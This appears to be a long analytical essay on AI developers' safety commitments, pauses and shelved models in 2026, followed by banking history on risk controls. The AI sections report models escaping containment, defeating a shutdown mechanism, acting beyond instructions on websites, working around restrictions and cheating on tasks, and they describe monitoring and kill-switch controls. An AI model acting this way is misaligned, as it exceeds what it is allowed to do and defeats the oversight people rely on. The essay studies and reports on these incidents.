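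Karnofsky's post also gives the most useful evidence about opportunity cost. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross the next thresholds within two years. Meeting the old requirements might then have meant pausing for years, which could have been extremely damaging to the company. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models were not yet that capable, or that the safeguards would be good enough. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments.

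Here an insider describes how the downsides of a delay influenced a risk assessment. He had a reason to emphasize this pressure, since it was part of his argument for changing the rule. But it is also awkward for an employee to admit, which makes his account more credible. Anthropic could have relieved the pressure by giving the assessment to someone with nothing to lose from a pause, but it mostly did so by removing the prospect of a pause.

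The policy did bind Anthropic when compliance was less disruptive. In May 2025, the company switched on its ASL-3 safeguards without being sure the model needed them. This took work across the company, and the filters that block dangerous requests sometimes annoyed customers by blocking harmless ones. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have achieved this level of protection without something like the policy, and the company later described the burden as reasonable. But it dropped the rule when a future threshold threatened to stop its main business.

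### What outsiders concluded in 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, criticized one of the new risk reports in its October 2026 *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by acting against human intentions. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one, rather than because of safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment." Material that Anthropic withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared from outside.

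The review supports part of the case for the February policy, because Anthropic gave a critic access to unflattering material. It also shows the policy's limits. If the risk is low because the models' abilities are limited, it will not stay low as they improve, and METR has no power to stop the next model.

A month later, the day before Anthropic listed its shares, the Center for AI Safety released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company." The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026) that the organizers cited the February decision and accused the company of racing to build self-improving AI while warning against it. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Tegmark signed the statement. The center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

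The number shows how much trust Anthropic had lost, but it does not measure the company's conduct, and signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development. Hendrycks, the center's director, has advised xAI, an Anthropic competitor. Anthropic's promises were also more explicit than most, so it was easier to tell when the company broke one.

The security startup Gray Swan compared developers' models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026), which covers 25 scenarios where an AI agent could cheat on its task.

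| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

All four developers face the same market pressure, but their results differ widely, as they did among banks before 2008. Grok 4.7 cheated about 60 times as often as Astra. The two Google models differ almost as much as the best and worst models in the table, so the figures cannot simply measure how careful each company is. OpenAI had the best result, even though it had shortened its tests and loosened its framework the year before. A company can weaken its written rules and still train a well-behaved model, and these tests do not show whether it would hold back a badly behaved one.

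Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, one of two resignations that autumn which added to the criticism. He warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026) also reported the view of Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. Hubinger put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% but judged current models low-risk. He was giving a personal estimate, not a company reply, and he accepted much of Coxon's point about the stakes.

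David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned by early October. He called the company's culture "broken," according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (October 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. Its pauses that autumn partly support this reply.

In his job, Robinson saw up close how OpenAI handled safety findings, so his judgment deserves more weight than an outsider's. But his resignation does not show how often executives overruled safety staff, and employees who stayed may disagree with him.

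### Money, rivalry, politics or better knowledge

If investors' money drives these changes, they might cluster around large funding rounds. The table lists each change with the large investment closest in time that the companies or their backers announced. It also includes Anthropic's first policy for comparison.

| Change | Date | Nearest large investment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic adopts its first policy | September 19, 2023 | Up to $4 billion from Amazon, 6 days later |
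| OpenAI dissolves Superalignment | May 2024 | $6.6 billion, about 5 months later |
| Google publishes a late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro | April 2025 | None, since Google pays from its own earnings |
| OpenAI loosens its framework | April 15, 2025 | $40 billion, 15 days earlier |
| Anthropic narrows its security standard | May 14, 2025 | $3.5 billion, about 10 weeks earlier |
| xAI releases Grok 4 without a report | July 9, 2025 | $10 billion in debt and shares, about a week earlier |
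| Anthropic drops its commitment to pause | February 24, 2026 | $30 billion, 12 days earlier |

Three of the six loosened or missed commitments came within about two weeks after a huge investment. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic drops flagship safety pledge to keep pace with rivals* (2026) mentioned the $30 billion investment alongside the policy change. But developers raise money so often that this timing is weak evidence of a connection. Anthropic announced four large investments in the year to February 2026, so about a third of the dates in that year fell within 30 days after one. Anthropic also adopted its strictest policy within a week of a large investment.

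Karnofsky had been pushing for the February change for about a year, which makes a direct link to that month's funding round even less likely. Money could still have had a more gradual influence. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and $380 billion in February 2026, so a long pause would have put about six times as much at risk. Nothing in the public record shows whether anyone at Anthropic made that comparison.

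Rivalry is a better-supported explanation, since the companies cite it themselves. OpenAI's framework refers to its competitors, and Anthropic made its remaining commitments to delay depend on those of its competitors. Google's late report shows that a developer can miss a promise without raising outside money. But competition is also a convenient excuse, because it sounds more responsible than a wish to keep growing. Anthropic acknowledged in its February policy that the situation it feared, in which careful developers pause while careless ones set the pace, "has not yet arisen."

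Politics probably mattered less. Anthropic blamed the climate in Washington, but Karnofsky wrote that the lack of regulation was not a recent discovery and had not prompted the change. That same week, the Pentagon threatened Anthropic with the loss of a $200 million contract unless it relaxed its limits on military use, but a source told Duffy and Eadicicco that the threat and the policy change were unrelated. Anthropic would not drop its objections to AI-controlled weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, so it was not abandoning every expensive principle, although $200 million is a small fraction of what a pause lasting years would cost.

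Better knowledge explains some of the smaller changes well, such as the less frequent but more thorough tests, but it explains dropping the commitment to pause less well. Anthropic had mainly learned that its tests could not show whether a model was dangerous. That is ordinarily a reason for more caution, and the company treated it as one in May 2025. In 2026, it argued instead that ambiguous results would not persuade other companies or governments to act, so pausing alone would achieve little. That argument may be correct, but it depends on what competitors would do, so rivalry is still part of the explanation.

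It is unclear whether competition or investment, the two main explanations, better accounts for OpenAI's changes in 2025. Google released a strong competing model on March 25, OpenAI announced its $40 billion funding round on March 31, and OpenAI's new framework followed on April 15. Anthropic's new policy could eventually provide a clearer test. If Anthropic gained a clear lead, it could no longer cite a competitor as its reason for going ahead, and the policy would require it to wait until it could make a strong case that the risk was contained, although Anthropic decides for itself whether it has such a lead.

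## Pauses, shelved models and delays at AI developers in 2026

A developer can loosen its written rules and still hold back a model when it matters. Between July and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic repeatedly stopped or postponed valuable work, while Anthropic was preparing and completing the largest share sale on record. If a boom simply eroded safety discipline, both companies should have continued that work. How much these decisions count against the erosion claim depends on what prompted them, what the companies gave up and whether they had a real choice.

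### OpenAI's two-week pause

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, an AI startup. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, the company immediately stopped running its most capable models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks, on the latest models it intended to release.

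A second finding came on August 7, when OpenAI concluded that Astra, a model still in development, might have reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability. Under the company's safety framework, as OpenAI wrote in 2025, a model that reaches this level needs adequate safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. OpenAI tightened its controls before it was sure that the rule applied, and confirmed the rating only on September 1, in *Path to Astra*.

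The rule explains only some of the restraint, since OpenAI had begun shutting down research work before the August 7 finding. The company made the decision itself. Under the framework, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, executives accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees them.

OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no dollar figure. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in mid-August. It said the new monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers. If OpenAI runs the same amount of this activity every week, a two-week pause would lose two weeks of work, while a year of monitoring would use as much computing power as about ten weeks of work. The permanent monitoring requirement is probably the larger sacrifice, although the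 pause attracted more attention. A spokesperson said that OpenAI would not pass the cost directly to customers, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

OpenAI also told employees below the top executives when to stop a training run, and few risk officers at banks before 2008 had instructions that clear. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that if the monitoring system raises its most serious kind of alert, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they must pause the run immediately.

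In the same post, OpenAI admitted that before the summer it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not monitored every run in which a model used tools. Its safety margin had been too thin, and the pause gave it time to rebuild that margin.

### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI paused again from September 20 to October 1. The halt covered training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). A model in a training run had got around the company's internet restrictions, and the mechanism for shutting it down had failed.

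Early reports disagreed about what triggered OpenAI's training pause. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, placed the decision a few hours after OpenAI disclosed on September 25 that its AI agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites during the summer. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the company's incident report instead links the pause to the separate event of September 20.

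The difference in dates matters for judging OpenAI's motives. If the company stopped on September 20, five days before the public learned about the federal websites, those headlines cannot have forced the decision. However, the earlier date comes from OpenAI itself.

OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and said it expected to pause again in future. It restarted after eleven days. No written rule seems to have required so broad a halt, since the August procedures were about pausing individual runs. OpenAI later said that its decision to pause training and evaluation had hurt its competitive position (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026), but it again published no estimate of how much.

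On September 28, while the pause was still in force, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that the company's researchers had raised concerns. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar." The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and the company had to weigh that against unauthorized behavior.

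This case is the strongest evidence from 2026 that safety discipline was working at an AI developer. OpenAI found the problem in its own tests before the public could use the model, and it put safety ahead of a planned launch. The model's persistence made it harder to control but probably also more valuable, since customers pay for persistence. No published threshold dictated the decision. The framework asks executives to judge whether safeguards are sufficient, and they could have judged this model good enough.

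OpenAI's loss was limited. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, two to six weeks after GPT-6.1 would have come out. OpenAI was also short of computing power. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported on September 11 that heavy use of Astra had led the company to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A company turning customers away loses less by postponing a new product. It might also use chips idled by a training pause to serve existing customers, though OpenAI has not said whether it did so.

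### Reviews before each step

A pause is temporary, so it does less for discipline than a rule that would stop the next dangerous run. OpenAI began writing such rules in the autumn. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on the day it shelved GPT-6.1, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. These documents would be based on safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk that engineers use in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

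By November 18, OpenAI had gone further. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* describes one review before staff can use a research model and another before the model is released to the public. OpenAI now runs frontier training without live internet access. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) adds that work stops automatically if monitors detect a model reaching the internet, and that staff can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds. These controls directly address the failed shutdown in September.

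OpenAI says these requirements are slowing its releases, which would mean they are more than a formality. But its own employees carry out the reviews, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was still rewriting its main safety document in August. The reviews will be easier to judge once a valuable model fails one in a month when no incident is in the news.

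### Anthropic's turn

When OpenAI announced its pause in August, Anthropic argued that its own guardrails already prevented the behavior that might make such a pause necessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But on October 9, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, in most cases by working around a restriction. At least one case dated from July, before Anthropic made its argument.

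Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Its own investigation led to the suspension, and no rule in its published policy plainly required it. The main drawback was probably less informative tests, because it is harder to learn how an agent behaves on the open internet without giving it access. The suspension did not by itself delay a product, so it is weaker evidence of safety discipline than OpenAI's decision to shelve a model.

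The more expensive decisions came on November 30, when Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced three voluntary measures:

- Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text.
- It would not release new frontier models to the general public until its filters against misuse improved.
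- For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable.

Amodei said that no incident prompted the training delay. According to the passage announcing it, reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic wanted better alignment and better security against theft of the model than it had at the time.

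Anthropic's written policy probably did not require this. Its remaining commitments to delay apply only if it has a clear lead or safer competitors, and Amodei said US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic therefore seems to have done more than it promised, which also leaves it free to stop.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. Roger Dearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, added that the delay was only one of several costly steps, and that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work. But postponing a huge training run also frees machines for customers or other research. Anthropic had been renting extra capacity at high prices, so the delay may have recovered some of its cost.

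The hold on public releases costs Anthropic nothing until it has a finished model that it would otherwise have sold, so it could turn out to be the cheapest of the three measures. It could also become the most expensive, because customers will leave if the filters take months to improve and a rival releases something better in the meantime.

### Two or three days

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, used a model to estimate how much time these measures would gain. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the median results. The table also includes the longer waiting period that Amodei wants the law to impose on every developer.

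| Measure | Modeled effect |
| --- | --- |
| Delay pretraining once, by six weeks | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later |
| Wait 14 days after every new frontier model | AI fully automates AI research about 2 weeks later, and can do nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later |
| Wait 60–90 days after every new frontier model | The same two milestones arrive about 2 months and 3.5–5 months later |

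Lifland thinks 2–3 days is a slight underestimate. The figure is so low mainly because Anthropic postponed one training run but continued its research, so researchers can keep improving the methods the run will use.

The waiting period is weak for a similar reason. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, point out that researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. They estimated that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's model, so their result is not an independent check on that model, and all of these figures depend on contested assumptions about how quickly AI will speed up research.

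Olle Häggström, a critic of Anthropic, had earlier compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometers an hour, with Dario Amodei offering to slow down to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he scornfully revised the 50 to 85. A 14-day wait for each of six more generations of models would total only 84 days.

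Amodei's six weeks and Lifland's 2–3 days are compatible because they measure different things. A company that starts its next model six weeks late may lose customers to rivals that started on time, even if the world reaches dangerous capabilities almost as soon. Anthropic's discipline should be judged by what the delay took from the company, whereas the safety benefit depends on how much time everyone else gained. But if Lifland's estimate also holds for Anthropic's own progress, the six-week delay set the company back by only a few days and was a smaller sacrifice than it sounded.

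### What Anthropic had told investors

Mowshowitz interpreted Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company needed AI that improves AI to keep up with rivals, so investors had little reason to expect the company to slow down alone. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement with 1,386 signatures from staff at frontier developers, also describes "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" AI research that AI itself accelerates.

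Anthropic slowed down unilaterally eleven days after the listing, with a 14-day wait that restricts the activity its business plan relies on. The delay gives some support to Mowshowitz's suspicion that the prospectus understated how much the company would give up for safety.

Amodei thinks the law should make every developer wait 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic will voluntarily wait only 14. He may have practical reasons for starting small, and he calls the wait an experiment. Still, the race models predict this gap, because waiting puts a firm at less of a disadvantage if its rivals have to wait too.

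Shareholders seemed to accept the delay. Anthropic's shares had fallen below the $83 offer price the week before. On the morning of the announcement they rose about 8% to $98.85, according to a Reuters report cited in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026). This added roughly $100 billion to $130 billion to the company's value, depending on the share count. One morning's trading in a new and volatile stock proves little. But if investors do reward a six-week delay, the delay was good for business, and by the definition of discipline it is weaker evidence of what Anthropic would give up.

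### Discipline, alarm or reputation

There are three possible explanations for this run of pauses. The safety controls may have worked as intended, the companies may have reacted to incidents and public alarm, or they may have wanted to protect their reputations, keep regulators away and please investors. If the controls worked, a rule or a failed test should have prompted the pauses, preferably before an incident, whereas a reaction would have come after an incident or public alarm.

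| Decision | Incident beforehand | Required by a written rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI stops some research and training, July–August | Yes | Partly, once Astra might be Critical |
| OpenAI pauses its most capable models, September | Yes | Probably not so broad a pause |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Not with this model, as far as is known | Left to the company's judgment |
| Anthropic cuts internet access in evaluations, October | Yes | Apparently not |
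| Anthropic delays pretraining, November | No, according to Amodei | Apparently not |
| Anthropic waits 14 days before research use | No specific one | No, it is an experiment |

Incidents are the best explanation for OpenAI's two training pauses, but alarm had also spread well beyond those events. By September 11, former researchers had issued public warnings, employees had resigned, and Siddiqui had reported that Altman, at a staff meeting, was discussing a joint pause with rival developers. GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence that controls worked, because it failed before it reached customers. But OpenAI stopped the model in the middle of a pause, when approving one with signs of unauthorized behavior would have been unusually hard to defend. Nobody can tell whether OpenAI would have stopped it in May on the same test results.

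Fear of government intervention is another plausible motive. Parekh (2026), in *'All Together Now' in AI*, recalls that in June the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's. A company that has seen this has good reason to pause voluntarily before the government forces it to. In August, members of Congress were calling for new measures, including an AI Kill Switch Act that Rep. Lieu's office publicized. The day before its president was due at a White House meeting on AI, OpenAI announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1.

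Pressure from Washington was inconsistent, however. According to Condon, President Trump said in late September that the US was not going to be "putting on brakes." A developer that cared only about pleasing the president could have taken this as permission to continue. But Parekh reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind all endorsed Amodei's September call for a slowdown within a day, while Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia had dissented. Endorsing a slowdown doesn't require a developer to give anything up, so it is much weaker evidence of discipline than shelving a model.

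Reputation is harder to rule out as a motive for Anthropic's training delay than for the other cases. Anthropic announced the delay twelve days after the public statement that called the company unsafe. Amodei argues that a company known for a responsible practice attracts better recruits, and that its competitors then copy the practice. If he is right, concern for reputation encourages safety discipline, at least while recruits and customers are paying attention.

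A desire to sell shares is a weaker explanation for the delay, because Anthropic announced the delay after the sale, so the announcement cannot have attracted buyers to the offering. Investors evidently did not think the news was bad, which weakens any suspicion that the company held it back until the sale was over.

Whichever explanation is right, these events count against the simple erosion claim, which implies that managers in a boom will dismiss small incidents and release the model anyway. OpenAI did the opposite twice, and then withheld a product for reasons its competitors could not have detected. The claim does fit the state of OpenAI's controls before July. OpenAI had to stop partly because its monitoring and containment had fallen behind its models, as one would expect of a company that had grown faster than its safeguards.

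### Banks tightened after they lost money

Banks usually became stricter only after heavy losses, as in 2008, and sometimes not even then, as after 1998. OpenAI and Anthropic responded earlier. None of the incidents in 2026 threatened either company with failure or did harm on the scale of a financial crisis. The closest parallel among banks is Goldman Sachs, which cut its mortgage exposure in December 2006 after ten days of small losses.

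The AI developers' restraint is also more impressive because OpenAI and Anthropic held back while they had more demand than they could serve. A bank that tightened its lending standards in 2009 gave up little, because few creditworthy customers wanted to borrow and it had little capital to lend.

Goldman had an advantage, though, because its traders could see a loss in dollars every evening, and cutting the exposure protected the firm's own money. An AI developer has to decide how seriously to take an incident that may have cost it nothing, and it also has a harder time knowing when the danger has passed. Amodei said Anthropic's delay would end when the company meets a higher standard of safety, but he also said it would end in January. If the company hasn't met the standard by January, it will have to choose between the standard and the date.

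## Arrangements that held up in banks and crypto firms

OpenAI and Anthropic chose to pause in 2026, and each could decide for itself when to start again. Banks before 2008 could similarly demote or ignore their risk officers. But some financial firms had arrangements that were harder to escape. At some, the owners had to pay for a failure out of their own pockets, or shareholders could not quickly replace the managers. At others, the law required reserves or kept customers' money out of the firm's reach.

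### Owners who owe more than they invested

Until the 1930s, shareholders in most American banks, unlike those in ordinary companies, could lose more than they paid for their shares. Under a rule called double liability, if the bank failed, they also owed its depositors and other creditors up to the par value of their shares, the amount originally paid in to the bank.

Suppose a bank has $100,000 of paid-in capital and $900,000 of deposits. An investor paid in $1,000, or 1% of the capital. The bank fails, and an official called a receiver sells its assets. The investor loses the $1,000 under any type of liability, but the type determines whether they owe more.

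| The assets sell for | Investor owes under limited liability | Investor owes under double liability | Depositors lose under limited liability | Depositors lose under double liability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $840,000 | Nothing | $600 | $60,000 | Nothing |
| $750,000 | Nothing | $1,000 | $150,000 | $50,000 |

The table assumes that every shareholder can pay. Double liability was mainly meant to make owners more careful beforehand. Suppose the bank is considering a loan that is equally likely to earn this investor $1,200 or to ruin the bank as badly as in the second row. On average, the loan gains the investor $100 under limited liability but loses them $400 under double liability, so with double liability the investor should want the bank to refuse it.

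The Great Depression provides a good test because a few states let the banks they regulated operate with limited liability while neighboring states did not. Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues (2021), in *Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure*, compared about 4,200 banks of similar size in eight pairs of neighboring areas. The same regional Federal Reserve Bank served both areas in each pair. They counted a bank as distressed if it closed, even temporarily, was taken over by another bank, or had to raise new capital to cover its losses.

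Between 1929 and February 1933, the distress rate was 8.4 percentage points higher at banks with limited liability (about 37%, compared with 29%). These banks did worse in all eight pairs. National banks had double liability everywhere, so the economists used them to adjust for differences in how hard the Depression hit each state. This adjustment made the estimate larger but less precise (*p* = 0.105).

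In 1928, the two groups had similar ratios of debt to assets and of cash to deposits, so their balance sheets showed similar risk. Aldunate and colleagues suggest that the limited-liability banks had made riskier loans, or that they gambled more after their first losses because their owners had less left to lose. Depositors may also have been quicker to withdraw from these banks. The extra payments from shareholders cannot directly explain the difference, since they came only after a bank had failed.

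Other studies are less favorable to double liability. Grossman (2001), in *Double Liability and Bank Risk Taking*, found that it made banks take less risk but did not guarantee stability in widespread crises. In his data, states with limited liability had more bank failures in normal times but fewer in crises, especially in 1930. Grossman used statewide figures. Aldunate and his co-authors compared individual banks much more closely, which is better suited to separating the effect of liability from that of local conditions. On borrowing, Kris Mitchener and Gary Richardson found that banks with limited liability borrowed more relative to their capital, but several other studies found no difference or the opposite.

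Double liability has some design weaknesses. Depositors who expect shareholders to cover their losses have less reason to watch the bank. Wealthy people may also avoid its shares, leaving them to owners who couldn't pay. And because the penalty is fixed at par value, it matters less in a boom. If the investor's shares rise from $1,000 to $5,000, a failure costs $5,000 under limited liability and $6,000 under double liability, so the extra penalty shrinks from 100% of the shares' value to 20%.

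Double liability ended for political reasons. During the Depression, receivers billed thousands of shareholders who were already in financial trouble and had never had a say in running the bank. Their resentment, together with the arrival of federal deposit insurance, led to repeal soon after 1933.

### Bankers who married before and after a change in the law

Small shareholders have little control over a bank's loans, so it should matter more whether the person in charge has something to lose. *For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) tests this among the presidents of New England's national banks from 1867 to 1880, who typically owned 10–20% of their bank's shares and had double liability on them.

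Under traditional American law, a wife's property became her husband's, so if his bank failed, its depositors could claim it. From the 1840s on, states passed laws that let married women keep their own property, but only if they married after the law took effect. Two otherwise similar bankers could therefore have very different amounts at stake, depending on when they married.

The three economists give an example in a summary for the economics site VoxEU. A banker with $100 marries a woman with $100 and puts $75 into his bank. If the bank fails, depositors can claim another $75 from the couple if they married before the law, but only the husband's remaining $25 if they married after it.

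Loans and other investments, relative to capital, were 7 to 10 percentage points higher at banks whose presidents had this protection. A bank took more risk after a protected president replaced an unprotected one, so it is unlikely that protected men simply worked at riskier banks. The difference appeared only where the wife's family was rich enough for the protection to matter. Protected presidents also made more risky and fraudulent loans and were slower to admit losses, and their banks lost more capital and deposits in the depression that followed the Panic of 1873.

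This is stronger evidence about managers' incentives than the studies of bankers' pay before 2008, because a marriage law, not a contract the bank had written, determined how much managers could lose. But it comes from small local banks, and modern executives have more ways to protect their wealth. In 2009, for example, Lehman's former chief executive, Richard Fuld, transferred a $13.5 million house in Florida to his wife for $100.

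Even unlimited liability can fail to restrain a bank's directors. When the City of Glasgow Bank collapsed in 1878, its shareholders owed everything the bank could not pay, and only 254 of the 1,819 were still solvent afterwards. The shareholders had every reason to restrain the directors but did not know about the bad loans, which the directors had hidden for years with false balance sheets.

### Managers whom shareholders cannot quickly replace

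Before 2008, many shareholders wanted riskier banks, or at least rewarded them, whereas making owners pay assumes that they will then want a safer bank. *Banks and the Global Credit Crisis* (Beltratti and Stulz, 2012) examines why some large banks lost so much more than others between July 2007 and December 2008. Its sample had 164 banks from 32 countries, whose shares lost 52% on average.

Todesco, in *Good Governance Was Not a Blessing During the Credit Crisis*, gives the returns for the worst and best quarters of the sample:

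| | Average return in 2006 | Average return, July 2007–December 2008 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Banks that did worst in the crisis | 38.7% | −85.2% |
| Banks that did best in the crisis | 26.0% | −15.2% |

Beltratti and Stulz also scored each board on features that investors usually favor, such as independent directors and transparency. Banks with more shareholder-friendly boards did significantly worse in the crisis. The journal version, *The Credit Crisis around the Globe* (2012), adds that these banks were no less risky than others before the crisis and cut their lending more during it. Stulz (2012) argued in conference slides that there was no theoretical reason to expect better-governed banks to take less risk.

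If a good board gives shareholders the risk they want, a bank might be safer when its managers can ignore shareholders. Ferreira, Kershaw and colleagues (2021) tested this on 276 American banks in *Management insulation and bank failures*. They used each bank's charter, bylaws and home-state law to work out how long a majority of shareholders would need to take control of the board. Shareholders could do it almost immediately at some banks, but at well over a third they would have had to win votes at two consecutive annual meetings.

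In 2008 and 2009, 56% of the banks in the sample took capital from the US government's main rescue program. Banks that had needed two meetings in 2003 were 19 percentage points less likely to do so. The gap was between 18 and 22 points after adjustments for size, debt, location and board makeup, and 38 points in a smaller sample with one more adjustment.

About three quarters of the banks had a staggered board, where only some directors face election each year. Having one is a common measure of how well protected managers are, but it did not by itself predict rescues. The protection also depended on other legal rules. At some of these banks, shareholders could remove directors without giving a reason or add enough new seats to outvote them, though these banks would have looked as insulated as the others on a checklist.

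But a rescue is a debatable measure of failure. Insulated banks were slightly less likely to apply for government money, though not significantly so, and much more likely to turn it down after the government had approved it. They may have been healthy enough to do without it, or their managers may have disliked the limits on pay that came with it and had no shareholders who could force them to accept. Ferreira and colleagues favor the first explanation, partly because the gap between insulated and other banks widened when they also counted banks too weak to qualify. But insulation did not predict profits or share returns during the crisis, which is puzzling if these banks were stronger. The researchers say their results do not establish cause and effect.

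A manager whose whole career depends on one bank may be more cautious than a shareholder who owns a little of many companies. But protecting managers from shareholder pressure helps only if they are cautious to begin with. Sam Bankman-Fried was about as well protected as a chief executive can be, so nobody could stop him at FTX.

Spain's savings banks, the *cajas*, had the same weakness on a much larger scale. They had no shareholders, but regional politicians sat on their governing bodies alongside depositors and employees, and the politicians wanted growth as shareholders would have. By 2007 the *cajas* made about half of the country's loans. Many lent enormous sums to property developers, often with the encouragement of local governments that wanted the construction. Of the 45 *cajas* that existed before the crisis, only two small ones survived in their original form.

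### Reserves that Spanish banks had to build in good years

The *cajas* failed despite a rule that economists admired around the world. Banks normally set money aside for a loan when it shows signs of trouble, so they set aside the least at the height of a boom, when profits are highest. In 2000, the Bank of Spain began to require dynamic provisions, reserves against losses that had not shown up yet. After a revision in the middle of the decade, a bank calculated each year's payment into its fund roughly like this:

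payment = *α* × (growth in loans) + *β* × (total loans) − (provisions for loans already in trouble)

Here *β* is the average yearly loss over a full economic cycle, and *α* adds a charge for new loans, which have not had time to go bad. The Bank of Spain set both numbers for each class of loan. When few loans were in trouble, the payment was positive and reduced the bank's reported profit. When many were, the payment was negative, meaning the bank took money out.

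Suppose a bank's loans grow from €100 billion to €110 billion in a good year, with only €0.2 billion of provisions for troubled loans. For loans of medium risk, *α* was 1.8% and *β* was 0.65%:

0.018 × €10 billion + 0.0065 × €110 billion − €0.2 billion ≈ €0.7 billion

The bank has to pay in €0.7 billion even though its managers see no sign of trouble. The formula's main advantage over a risk officer is that it uses figures the bank already reports, so the managers do not have to predict a recession or win an argument with the sales staff.

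The fund helped during the crisis. *Macroprudential Policy, Countercyclical Bank Capital Buffers, and Credit Supply* (Gabriel Jiménez, Steven Ongena and colleagues, 2017) compared companies that had borrowed from different Spanish banks. When a company's banks had built up these provisions by one percentage point more relative to their loans, its credit grew by about nine percentage points more during the crisis, and its employment by about six percentage points more.

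But the fund was far too small. The rule capped it at 125% of *α* times total loans, or about €2.5 billion for the bank in the example. If 3% of the bank's loans went bad in one year, it would need €3.3 billion. The formula would let it withdraw €2.6 billion, slightly more than the cap, so the bank would enter a second bad year with an empty fund. Spain had several bad years, and unemployment rose from about 8% in 2007 to 26% in 2013. In 2012, the other eurozone countries offered Spain up to €100 billion to rescue its banks, and it used about €41 billion.

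The Bank of Spain had based the required provisions on past losses, and the property boom was larger than anything in that record. The provisions also did little to slow the boom, since companies that could borrow less from one bank mostly went to another. The 2005 revision, which brought the rule closer to international accounting standards, loosened it slightly for most banks while property lending was still growing fast. A rule that works automatically in good years still depends on the numbers regulators choose, and they can set those numbers too low after a run of calm years.

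### Customer assets that FTX could not touch

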